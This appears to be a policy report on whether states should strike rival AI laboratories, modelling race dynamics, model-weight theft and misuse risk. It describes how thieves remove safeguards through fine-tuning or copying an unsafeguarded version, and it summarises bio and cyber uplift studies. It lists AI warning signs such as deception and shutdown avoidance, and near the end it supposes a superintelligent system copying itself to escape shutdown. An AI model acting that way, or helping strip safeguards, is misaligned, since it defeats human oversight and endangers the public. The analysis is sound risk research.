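Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which draw up a list of warning signs and then look for documented cases. Their seven signs include deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised efforts to acquire resources. A government could apply the list to a rival's laboratories, but it would need to consider where the cases came from, because a laboratory that looks hard for bad behaviour and publishes what it finds will have a worse record than one that barely tests its models. If other states treated disclosure as a reason to attack, laboratories would have a strong incentive to stop disclosing.

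An outsider might still recognise an extreme case, such as a project whose senior staff fled and described reckless experiments. It is much harder to tell whether an ordinary laboratory is careful or careless, and satellite images may not show the difference.

### What would happen after the project stopped

A strike could stop a dangerous project without making the world safer. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If a strike stops it, there is a 70% chance that a less careful developer will reach the same capability, and that developer would then have a 15% chance of causing a disaster. The risk after the strike is 70% of 15%, or 10.5%, which is slightly higher than before, even without counting the risk of war.

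The result changes if researchers use the delay to improve their safeguards. If they cut the second developer's risk to 5%, the total would fall to 3.5%. Whether a strike makes sense therefore depends largely on how long the delay would last and what would happen during it.

Stopping one laboratory would not gain much time, because several American companies are at the frontier and Chinese developers are three to eight months behind. The next developer might also be worse at controlling its models.

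Sabotage could also damage the work that makes AI safer. Safety researchers need computing power and access to the newest models, so destroying a data centre could end their experiments. If someone secretly interferes with a model's training, researchers who find unexplained behaviour in the model may struggle to tell whether it comes from tampering or from a fault that would have appeared anyway.

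A country whose AI project was attacked might respond by taking greater risks. Its government could give the surviving laboratories more money and fewer restrictions, and exclude outside evaluators in case some were spies. Other countries might speed up their own projects because they saw a chance to take the lead or feared being attacked next. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race already draws resources away from research on control, and an attack would probably make this worse.

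Commercial competition would also continue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, interprets the company's position as being that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates research, and that any slowdown has to include the whole industry. Attacking one company would not change those incentives for the others.

The case for a strike is strongest if one project is far ahead of the others and everyone has agreed on how to use the time gained, but neither condition holds in late 2026.

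### Cheaper remedies

Governments could try to negotiate limits on the most dangerous work. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last, because armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger it. They also argue that a treaty without verification would be ineffective, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying but not so much that they threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence because a project would need very large data centres that are visible from outside and separate from most civilian AI. They concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training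 over many sites or needed far less computing power.

Their solution works better for an agreement not to build superintelligence than for an agreement to build it carefully. Satellites can help inspectors count data centres, but to judge a laboratory's safeguards, inspectors must look inside, where they may learn things that would help a competitor. Anthropic cited this risk to explain its redactions. But it did let METR's staff in, so some inspection is possible even when the information is valuable.

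Force might also have a role in enforcing an agreement. Katzke and Futerman quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in 2023 that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to uphold an international ban. Katzke and Futerman think that states that understood the danger would seldom need such enforcement, since the prospect of conflict might be enough. A state enforcing the ban would also be bound by it, unlike a government that attacks a rival while its own laboratories continue their work.

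### Why a worried state should slow down itself

If automated research endangers everyone, a government has the same reason to restrain its own laboratories as to stop a rival's. Its own project could also be making the rival hurry, which would be a further reason for restraint. Slowing down would have drawbacks, but it would not risk starting a war. Until a government has tried it, it can hardly claim that no milder remedy exists.

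This objection does not prove that the rival's project is safe, since a hypocrite can be right about a danger. Supporters of racing also answer that one country cannot safely slow down unless the other does. Game theory can show when they are correct.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to show restraint if the other does, but to race if the other races. In the table, higher numbers are better, and the row state's result comes first.

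| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The paper prints the two unequal results in the opposite order, but this arrangement matches its definition of the game.

If the other state holds back, racing reduces a state's result from 10 to 2. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why winning alone might be so unattractive: the race could cause a war, the winner could lose control of the system, and the few people who commanded it could overthrow democracy at home. But if the other state races, holding back gives 0 and racing gives 1. The outcome is stable if both states race or both hold back, because neither gains by changing its choice alone.

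With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for a state if the other has more than a one in nine chance of doing the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the other state's chance of holding back would have to exceed one half. The numbers are illustrative, however, and a leader who thought that winning alone was worth 12 would race whatever the other side did.

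### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, work out when each kind of game applies. Two countries choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which gives less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will be first to develop AGI. The model uses four quantities:

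- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline path comes first when the other accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

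The left side is what a country expects to gain if it accelerates and the other does not. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, which makes the left side 2. The expected results are then as follows, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 4 − c, 8 − c |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 8 − c, 4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

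If c is 1, a country that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 when its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 when its rival accelerates too. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. A promise of restraint would not help, since each would gain by breaking it.

If c is 3, accelerating alone gives only 5, so a country prefers the baseline path as long as the other stays on it. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma. But holding back can still require a lot of trust. In this example, a country should hold back only if the chance that the other will too is greater than 2/c, which is two thirds when c is 3 and one tenth when c is 20.

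In this model, a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, because the first country to accelerate creates all the danger and the second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If the second country added more than 2 to the loss in this example, it would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

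They also consider countries that choose repeatedly whether to cooperate until AGI arrives. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings better returns in the meantime. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic makes the first condition harder to meet.

Neither model includes the option of attacking a rival, so they cannot show whether a strike would be worthwhile. They do show why a government might keep racing even though it sincerely fears the result, and they suggest that a government could sometimes get a rival to slow down by proving its own restraint.

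### Trusting only one's own care

Both models treat the two countries alike, but governments may not. An American official might think that American developers have a 1% chance of losing control and Chinese ones a 20% chance. The official could support both an American project and a strike on the Chinese one without contradiction, because the aim would be to keep a dangerous technology away from people the official considers careless.

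Katzke and Futerman give a less extreme example, in which the United States believes its own superintelligence project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance. If the US government considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will choose its own project, despite the danger to humanity. But if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, the same reasoning would lead it to hold back.

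National governments need evidence to be confident that their own countries' AI projects are careful, and they may have surprisingly little. Anthropic's public report made the company's acceleration seem smaller to American readers than its private report did, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the company to learn more.

China's leaders could reason the same way about American laboratories. Suppose each government trusted its own project, but each project had an independent 15% chance of disaster. If both went ahead, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 28%. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries share the same view of the risks, and suggest studying differing perceptions in future work. An outside assessment that both governments accepted would reduce the difference in their perceptions, but each would have to let the assessors examine its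 own laboratories.

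## The fear of misuse once a model is stolen

Inspectors might convince a government that a rival's laboratory was careful, but that care would matter much less once someone else had a copy of the laboratory's model. The danger would then depend on who had the copy and what they could do with it.

### Possible holders

Holders differ in how carefully they would handle a model. A careful holder guards it against further theft, supervises what it does and limits who can use it. Holders also differ in how much threats would restrain them, since deterrence works only on people who have something to lose and whom others can identify. The ratings below are rough judgements, and individual holders will differ.

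| Holder | Care in handling the model | Response to threats |
|---|---|---|
| Rival superpower | Probably high, since a secret copy is worth more, but lower in a race | Strong: it has cities, an economy and a government to lose |
| Small hostile state | Uncertain: it may have little experience with such systems | Fairly strong against mass killing, weaker against acts it can deny |
| Criminal group | Low: it may sell copies | Partial: members fear prison, but may live where police can't reach them |
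| Terrorist group | Low | Weak, especially if members expect to die |
| Everyone, after public release | Anything from excellent to none | Threats can't deter people who expect to stay anonymous |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide holders more simply. They would deter superpowers, but keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", a term that covers both terrorist groups and small pariah states. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that separates states from individuals instead. Defenders may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but they mostly have to deter a state programme. Small hostile states count as rogue actors under the first division and as states to be deterred under the second. North Korea's leaders want to stay in power, which gives them a strong reason not to start an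 epidemic, but they might well use a stolen model for thefts they could deny.

A stolen model can also pass from one holder to another. Spies might steal it for a superpower that guards it well, and an insider there might later sell it to criminals. Public release is the extreme case, because the danger then depends on the worst holders rather than the typical one. If one holder in 100,000 would attempt a mass killing, probably none of three organisations holding the model would do so, but about ten of a million people who downloaded it would.

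### Safeguards that a thief can remove

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, explains that the two have the same weights. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos.

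The blocks on misuse depend largely on software that runs alongside the model. Classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations, can stop an exchange. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that switches to a less capable model after some biology questions. The company also watches for suspicious customers. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that it blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A thief running the model on private machines would avoid both the software and the monitoring.

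A stolen model keeps some protection, because developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports high refusal rates against hostile prompts even when testers switched off the outer safeguards. But a thief can train the model further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so the model never learns it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this method in October 2026 on openly available models of proteins. The method worked, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

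A thief might not need to remove a stolen model's refusals. Anthropic's testers use a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has no safeguards, and someone who broke into the company's systems might be able to copy that version.

If a developer discovers a new danger in a model that it runs itself, it can add a filter or suspend an account within hours. After a public release, it can't do either for copies that people have downloaded. A government could forbid large cloud companies from running the model. That would inconvenience many users, but anyone with suitable hardware could still run it. The victim of a theft can threaten or bargain with a foreign government that has the only stolen copy, but not with everyone who has downloaded a publicly released one.

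### What current models add to biological attacks

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large laboratory trial run in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempted tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The others had only the internet, and nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

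Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, chance could easily explain the difference. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, though. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

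AI made a much bigger difference in work that needed no laboratory. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices answered hard biology questions, sometimes over many hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI.

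One explanation for the gap is that novices lack practical skill, which a text conversation can't easily give them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, supports this view and stresses that describing a dangerous design is far from carrying it out. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, propose another explanation: the models often gave bad advice.

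Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined conversations and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. At one stage, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having made the right choices on paper. Only 12 of them succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a sound plan was 41%, not 21%. The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the other 27, so the trial probably understates what a current model would add, though it doesn't show by how much.

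Anthropic has tested a newer model, Mythos 5.1, though not in a comparable laboratory trial. The company says it can't be certain, but it treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. It judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

Biology experts gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it matches a world-leading specialist. The model made large errors of scale and presented some guesses as figures. People who knew enough to challenge it usually caught these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic staff with scientific training worked with the model on an attack plan, and reviewers considered the results only marginally feasible.

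These findings suggest that a stolen model would currently help a state's trained biologists more than it would help untrained terrorists. Anthropic concluded that without safeguards an earlier version, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is somewhat reassuring, since governments are easier to deter than terrorists. But a small group with one or two competent biologists could also catch many of the model's errors.

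### What current models add to cyberattacks

Someone who steals a model to attack computers does not need a laboratory, and the model can do much of the work itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its Critical level for cybersecurity. As OpenAI defines it, a model reaches that level if it can do either of the following:

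- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build attacks on known flaws. Public tests may have been in a model's training data, so OpenAI also wrote its own test using serious flaws that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

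A hacking test is easier than a real attack in some respects, because no defender is watching for an intruder. Even so, the evidence that current models could help criminals is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Criminals also have an obvious use for cyberattacks, whereas few would profit from an epidemic.

Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic sells a product based on Mythos 5.1 that searches a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. An attacker with a stolen copy would gain most from flaws that defenders had not yet found or repaired.

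### Fearon's argument that misuse is the larger danger

In his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that governments worry too much about a rival getting AGI first. The rival could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying its enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used or by building a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to make either possible.

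A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. No system, however intelligent, would have the information to calculate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also make the task harder at modest cost, for example with decoys or by moving its weapons at random. Missile defence would face similar problems, and an enemy could deliver its weapons by other means.

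Fearon uses North Korea to show that an economic lead gives a country little power over a nuclear-armed rival. The United States is far richer and has thousands more warheads, but it can't safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. By the same reasoning, even explosive growth from AGI would not enable either the United States or China to conquer the other.

He therefore expects the worst effects on security to come from what he calls the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction, because AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. He also expects AGI to improve propaganda that destroys trust within societies. He thinks sudden wonder weapons or a new balance of global power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks, and that the spread of destructive abilities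 deserves more attention. He has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so his ranking does not cover loss of control.

Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Fearon about nuclear deterrence because they think AI might reveal the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence effective. Fearon accepts that AI could temporarily weaken a country's ability to retaliate, and that the country's efforts to restore that ability might themselves be dangerous. His argument also doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons, and nuclear states might still lose territory that they cared about less than survival.

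Even with these limits, his argument makes the power motive look weaker than the fear of misuse. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion because the victim knows whom to punish, but it is of little use against an unknown group that has released a disease.

### Obstacles that small groups still face

Fearon notes that even after a non-state group learns to make a biological or chemical agent, producing and delivering it on a large scale brings new difficulties and gives the authorities more chances to notice. A highly infectious agent that spread by itself would avoid much of this problem, and he sees such an agent as a possible danger from AGI. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

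In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, but its attempted biological attacks failed. Its members misunderstood some of the materials they were working with. A reliable model might correct that kind of error, so the case is less reassuring than it used to be.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on attackers' inexperience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their colleagues draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, physical obstacles matter more than knowledge. A stolen model doesn't supply materials or equipment, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse customers who request a known pathogen.

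The group must also obtain the model and enough hardware to run it. Terrorists are more likely to get a frontier model from a careless thief or a public leak than by breaking into a leading laboratory themselves.

### How much danger the theft adds

Openly available models trail the frontier by about three to eight months, so they will probably catch up with today's best model even if nobody steals it. A theft may therefore bring forward a danger that was already coming, and how much danger it adds depends on what happens in those months.

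FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A theft increases the threat at once, while better defences gradually reduce vulnerability. The added period of danger can then be worked out from three dates, counted in months from the day a developer finishes a dangerous model:

- s is when a thief copies it.
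- T is when an open model reaches the same ability.
- D is when defences are good enough to contain that ability.

If the theft comes before the other two dates, it adds the smaller of T − s and D − s months of danger. Suppose a thief copies the model after two months and open models catch up after eight.

| Defences ready | Months of danger without theft | Months of danger with theft | Added by theft |
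|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After 12 months | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| After 30 months | 22 | 28 | 6 |

If defences take six months, the theft causes all the danger, since the world would otherwise have been ready before the open model arrived. If they take 30 months, the theft adds only about a quarter to a period of danger that would have been long anyway. Preventing the theft would still be worthwhile, but finishing the defences a year earlier would shorten that period by twice as much.

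A stolen model is less dangerous while the thief keeps it private, because only one holder can misuse it rather than millions. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.25% a month when anyone can download the model and 0.05% when only one criminal group has it. Over six months, the theft would then add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack if the group kept the model private, and about 1.5 percentage points if it published the model immediately.

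BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of that name, says that 23% of the best specialised AI tools for biology have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Attackers can already get the open-source tools without stealing a general model, though a stolen model might help someone without training to use them.

The calculation can also understate the harm. It assumes that an open model with the same dangerous ability will appear, but developers might stop publishing their best models, or governments might forbid it. A theft could then release an ability that would otherwise have stayed secure for years. Open models may also be further behind in the particular skills an attacker needs.

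Repeated theft would be worse than a single theft. A group that stole one model would lose its advantage when open models caught up, but a group with lasting access to a laboratory could take each new model as it appeared. The second group would always be several months ahead of what the public could use.

Theft would be especially harmful in cybersecurity, where defenders benefit from having the best models first. FAS recommends delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening defence. If a developer gives software companies a new model eight months before an open equivalent appears, the companies have eight months to find and repair the flaws it can detect. If a thief takes the model after one month, the companies have only that month, and a hospital or power company that is slow to install the repairs may remain exposed long after the theft.

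## Whether expected theft raises or lowers the incentive to strike

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both power and safety as possible motives for sabotaging a rival's project. Expected theft weakens the power motive but can strengthen the safety motive, so a government has to weigh the two effects to tell whether expected theft makes a strike more attractive.

### A formula for the incentive

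The formula below puts both fears on one scale. It is an illustration devised for this report, and its numbers are invented. A strike pays when

s × [(1 − a)P + (H + qD)L] > C

The left side is the expected harm that a strike would prevent, or the gain from striking. The letters have these meanings:

- s is the share of the threat that a strike removes.
- a is the chance that the state considering the strike obtains the model itself, soon enough to match the rival.
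- P is that state's loss if the rival has a lead it cannot match.
- H is the chance that the original project causes a catastrophe.
- q is the chance that careless holders obtain the model.
- D is the chance of catastrophe that those holders add if they get it.
- L is the loss from a catastrophe.
- C is the cost of striking, including retaliation.

The power motive contributes (1 − a)P, and the safety motive contributes (H + qD)L. P corresponds to the shift in power in Burdette and Demelash's framework, s to the effectiveness of preventive strategies, and C to their cost. Their framework concerns the balance of power, so the terms for catastrophe are additions to it.

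Suppose P is 100 and L is 1,000, so the government considers a catastrophe ten times as bad as facing a rival's unmatched lead. The original project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike would remove 90% of the threat. The expected harm from striking is 150, equivalent to a 15% chance of starting a war as bad as the catastrophe. If nobody can steal the model, the gain from striking is 0.9 × (100 + 50) = 135, which is less than the expected harm, so the government is better off not striking.

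### When theft makes a strike more attractive

Weak security may expose a model to everyone at once. If the striking state and careless holders are equally likely to get a copy, a and q are the same number, t, and the gain becomes

s × [P + HL + t(DL − P)]

The gain from striking therefore rises with the chance of theft exactly when D × L is greater than P, meaning that the catastrophe risk from careless holders, multiplied by the harm a catastrophe would do, exceeds the loss from a rival's unmatched lead. The other quantities affect whether a strike is worthwhile, but not whether theft makes it more or less attractive. If P is 100 and L is 1,000, theft raises the incentive to strike when D is above 10%.

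Suppose that t is 0.8. The power motive then falls from 100 to 20. If careless holders would add a 7% chance of catastrophe, the safety motive rises from 50 to 106. The gain from a strike is 0.9 × 126, or about 113, which is less than it was without theft and too little to make a strike worthwhile. If they would add a 15% chance, the safety motive rises to 170 and the gain is 0.9 × 190 = 171, which is enough. At that level of danger, a strike is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is greater than one in three.

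Since the threshold is P divided by L, people who disagree about how much AI matters for national power should also disagree about how theft affects the incentive to strike. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a rival with AGI would still have to respect other countries' nuclear weapons, which suggests a small P. If P is only 20, the threshold falls to 2%. Striking a project that nobody can steal from then brings a gain of 63. With an 80% chance of theft and a D of 15%, the gain rises to about 157, just enough to make the strike worthwhile.

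Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI could rupture the balance of power, so their P would be much larger. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government considers Chinese military dominance as bad as losing control of a superintelligence. P then equals L, and theft could raise the incentive to strike only if D exceeded 100%, which is impossible. A rival's poor security should therefore always lower such a government's incentive to strike, though it might still want to. If P and L are both 1,000, theft with a D of 15% cuts the gain from 945 to 333, which is still more than twice the cost.

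### Who steals matters more than how likely theft is

Theft by the striking state affects only the power motive, and theft by careless holders affects only the safety motive. The table compares these cases with D at 15% and the original values of P, L, H, s and C.

| Who is likely to obtain the model | a | q | Gain from a strike | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 135 | No |
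| The striking state only | 0.8 | 0 | 63 | No |
| Careless holders only | 0 | 0.8 | 243 | Yes |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 171 | Yes |

If the striking state and careless holders are equally likely to succeed at theft, raising that chance from zero to certainty increases the gain from a strike only from 135 to 180. If only one of them is likely to steal the model, with an 80% chance of success, the gain is 63 when the thief is the striking state and 243 when the thieves are careless holders. When careless holders are the only likely thieves, a one in nine chance that they succeed is enough to make a strike worthwhile. When the striking state is the only likely thief, a strike is not worthwhile however likely the theft is to succeed.

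A government that learns its rival's laboratory has an "80% chance of being robbed" therefore knows very little about how the theft would affect its interests unless it also knows who the thieves would be. Theft raises the incentive to strike when qDL is greater than aP. If D is 15%, careless holders must be more than two thirds as likely as the striking state to get a copy. If D is 7%, they must be over 40% more likely than the striking state to get one.

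The two chances can differ greatly, because a great power's spies can get past defences that would stop a criminal group. RAND sets out five levels of security, each describing the protection an organisation would probably need against one of five classes of attacker. Suppose a laboratory can keep out all but the best-equipped states, so that a is 0.8 and q is 0.1. The gain from a strike is then about 77. If the laboratory improves its defences until nobody can get in, the gain returns to 135.

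On these numbers, a rival that wanted to avoid attack would do best to shut out criminals but remain open to spies from the state most likely to attack it. Governments would be reluctant to adopt that policy, but the result fits a dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe for an American superintelligence project. Adversaries may keep pace with the project if their espionage works, and may resort to military force if it fails. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, suggests that better protection also gives both sides more reason to hurry, because it makes winning more valuable and losing worse. The post presents this as a plausible side effect and does not claim that better security is harmful overall.

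The low figure of 63 for theft by the striking state depends on two assumptions. One is that the state guards its copy. If there were a one in four chance that criminals or insiders would steal that copy, q would rise to 0.2 and the gain to 90. The state can reduce this risk itself by protecting the copy.

It also assumes that a stolen copy is as useful to the thief as the original is to its developer, which is unlikely if the thief is short of chips. If a copy removes only half of the disadvantage, an 80% chance of theft reduces the power motive from 100 to 60 rather than 20. When both kinds of thief may succeed and D is 7%, the gain then rises from 113 to about 149, almost enough to justify a strike. American controls on chip exports could therefore make Chinese leaders less willing to rely on espionage, even if they were sure it would succeed.

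### How long the lead lasts

The chance *a* leaves out how long the theft might take. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, treat time more carefully in a model of how new weapons spread. Two states bargain repeatedly, and in every period each has some chance of acquiring the weapon, which depends on its technical ability and its skill at espionage. Once one state has the weapon, the other is at least as likely to get it as before, because it knows that the weapon works and can try to steal it from the first.

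If thieves had a 20% chance of success each month, the leader's advantage would last five months on average. They would have a 79% chance of succeeding within seven months, the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. If the monthly chance were 5%, the advantage would last 20 months on average, and the chance of success within seven months would be 30%. So a = 0.8 is plausible for a determined state with several months to try, but not for one that needs the model within weeks.

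Bas and Coe find that preventive war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. In their model, governments act on what they expect, so a state may fight to prevent a shift that would never have occurred, or do nothing before one that does.

Their example of the second mistake is the United States after 1945. Bas and Coe argue that the United States made no forceful effort to protect its nuclear monopoly partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take a long time to copy the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and Katzke and Futerman note that key information had leaked to the Soviets from the American project.

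The case also shows that for a state already ahead, the expected loss from theft by the rival is aP instead of (1 − a)P, so an 80% chance that the rival will copy its model means an expected loss of 80. Every kind of theft therefore adds to a leader's fear, though the leader would aim any strike at the likely thief.

### Why the pressure peaks before a leak

Suppose the copies are already out and everyone has one, so a and q are both 1. The striking state has caught up, and D is 15%, so the threat is worth 200, more than in any earlier case except theft by careless holders alone. But s might fall to 0.2, because destroying the original laboratory would leave the copies running elsewhere. The gain from a strike is then 0.2 × 200 = 40, far below its cost.

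If everyone could see the leak coming, the threat just before it would also be worth 200, but a strike could still remove 90% of it, a gain of 180. The incentive to strike is therefore highest at the last moment when the model exists in one place, and it drops sharply as soon as copies spread.

Expected theft gives a worried government a deadline. If it learns that criminals have entered a rival laboratory's network, it may have days to decide whether to attack, with little time to check the report or ask the rival about it. A government that would normally prefer negotiation might strike because negotiation takes too long. The rival could try to reassure it by showing that the intruders had failed, but that would mean revealing details of its security to a potential attacker.

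The government may also be too late without knowing it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so even the victim may not notice a theft for some time. Suppose a strike is worth 171 if the model has not yet leaked and 40 if it has. If the strike has a cost of 150, it is worthwhile only if the government thinks there is less than a 16% chance that copies are already out. A report of an intrusion makes a strike more urgent, but it also raises the estimated chance of a leak and may push it above 16%.

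The timing is different if the state considering a strike is the only likely thief. As its spies make progress, a rises and q stays at zero, so the pressure to strike falls steadily. Once the state has a usable copy, only the danger from the original project remains, and the gain from a strike is 45. The state does best to wait, provided its spies report their progress reasonably honestly.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a state would be especially likely to risk war if its rival's leading AI systems were evidently improving themselves at an accelerating rate. In the formula, such news would raise P and H together, which could quickly increase the pressure to strike. If theft also seemed likely, the state would have to act before the systems improved much further and before anyone copied them.

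### Leaders who discount the catastrophe

The threshold depends on how leaders judge the danger, and they may misjudge it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They observe that this complacency may lead leaders to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but it also makes them less likely to start a preventive war over it.

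If leaders put the loss from a catastrophe (L) at 500 instead of 1,000, the gain from a strike is about 113 without theft and about 95 with an 80% chance of theft by both kinds of thief and a D of 15%. Theft raised the incentive to strike at the full value of L, but it lowers the incentive once leaders discount the catastrophe by more than a third.

Expected theft could therefore make leaders calmer while the world becomes more dangerous. They would be reassured that the rival's lead won't last, and pay less attention to the people who will end up with the model. This is probably the more common mistake, because foreign ministries and general staffs have spent centuries thinking about the power of rival states and almost no time on AI escaping control.

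Theft could also make the original developer more reckless, but the formula omits this effect because it keeps H fixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario exercise in which the weights of an advanced model leak to a foreign power and set off a race to copy and scale up the system. A developer that has just lost its lead has reason to rush its next model, which leaves less time for testing. If only the striking state stole the model and H rose from 5% to 13%, the theft would no longer reduce that state's incentive to strike, because the extra danger from the race would cancel out the fall in the power motive.

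### Strikes that fail or make matters worse

A value of 0.9 for s is generous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough.

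With a cost of 150 and a D of 15%, a strike is worthwhile only if it removes enough of the threat. The minimum is 79% if both kinds of thief have an 80% chance of stealing the model, 56% if careless holders are the only likely thieves, and 100% if nobody can steal it.

Other developers make those percentages harder to reach. A strike might remove 90% of the danger from one project, but if there is an even chance a similar project will soon replace it, s is about 0.45, and the gain falls from 171 to about 86. The lower figure is more realistic because several American companies are near the frontier.

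A strike could also cause the leak it was meant to prevent. Engineers might move backups to less secure sites, guards might leave their posts, and a furious government might publish the weights so that its attacker gained nothing. Rendall and colleagues add that a superintelligent system might spread copies of itself to avoid being shut down. In the case where the gain is 171, the strike would no longer be worthwhile if it added more than 14 percentage points to the chance that careless holders get the model.

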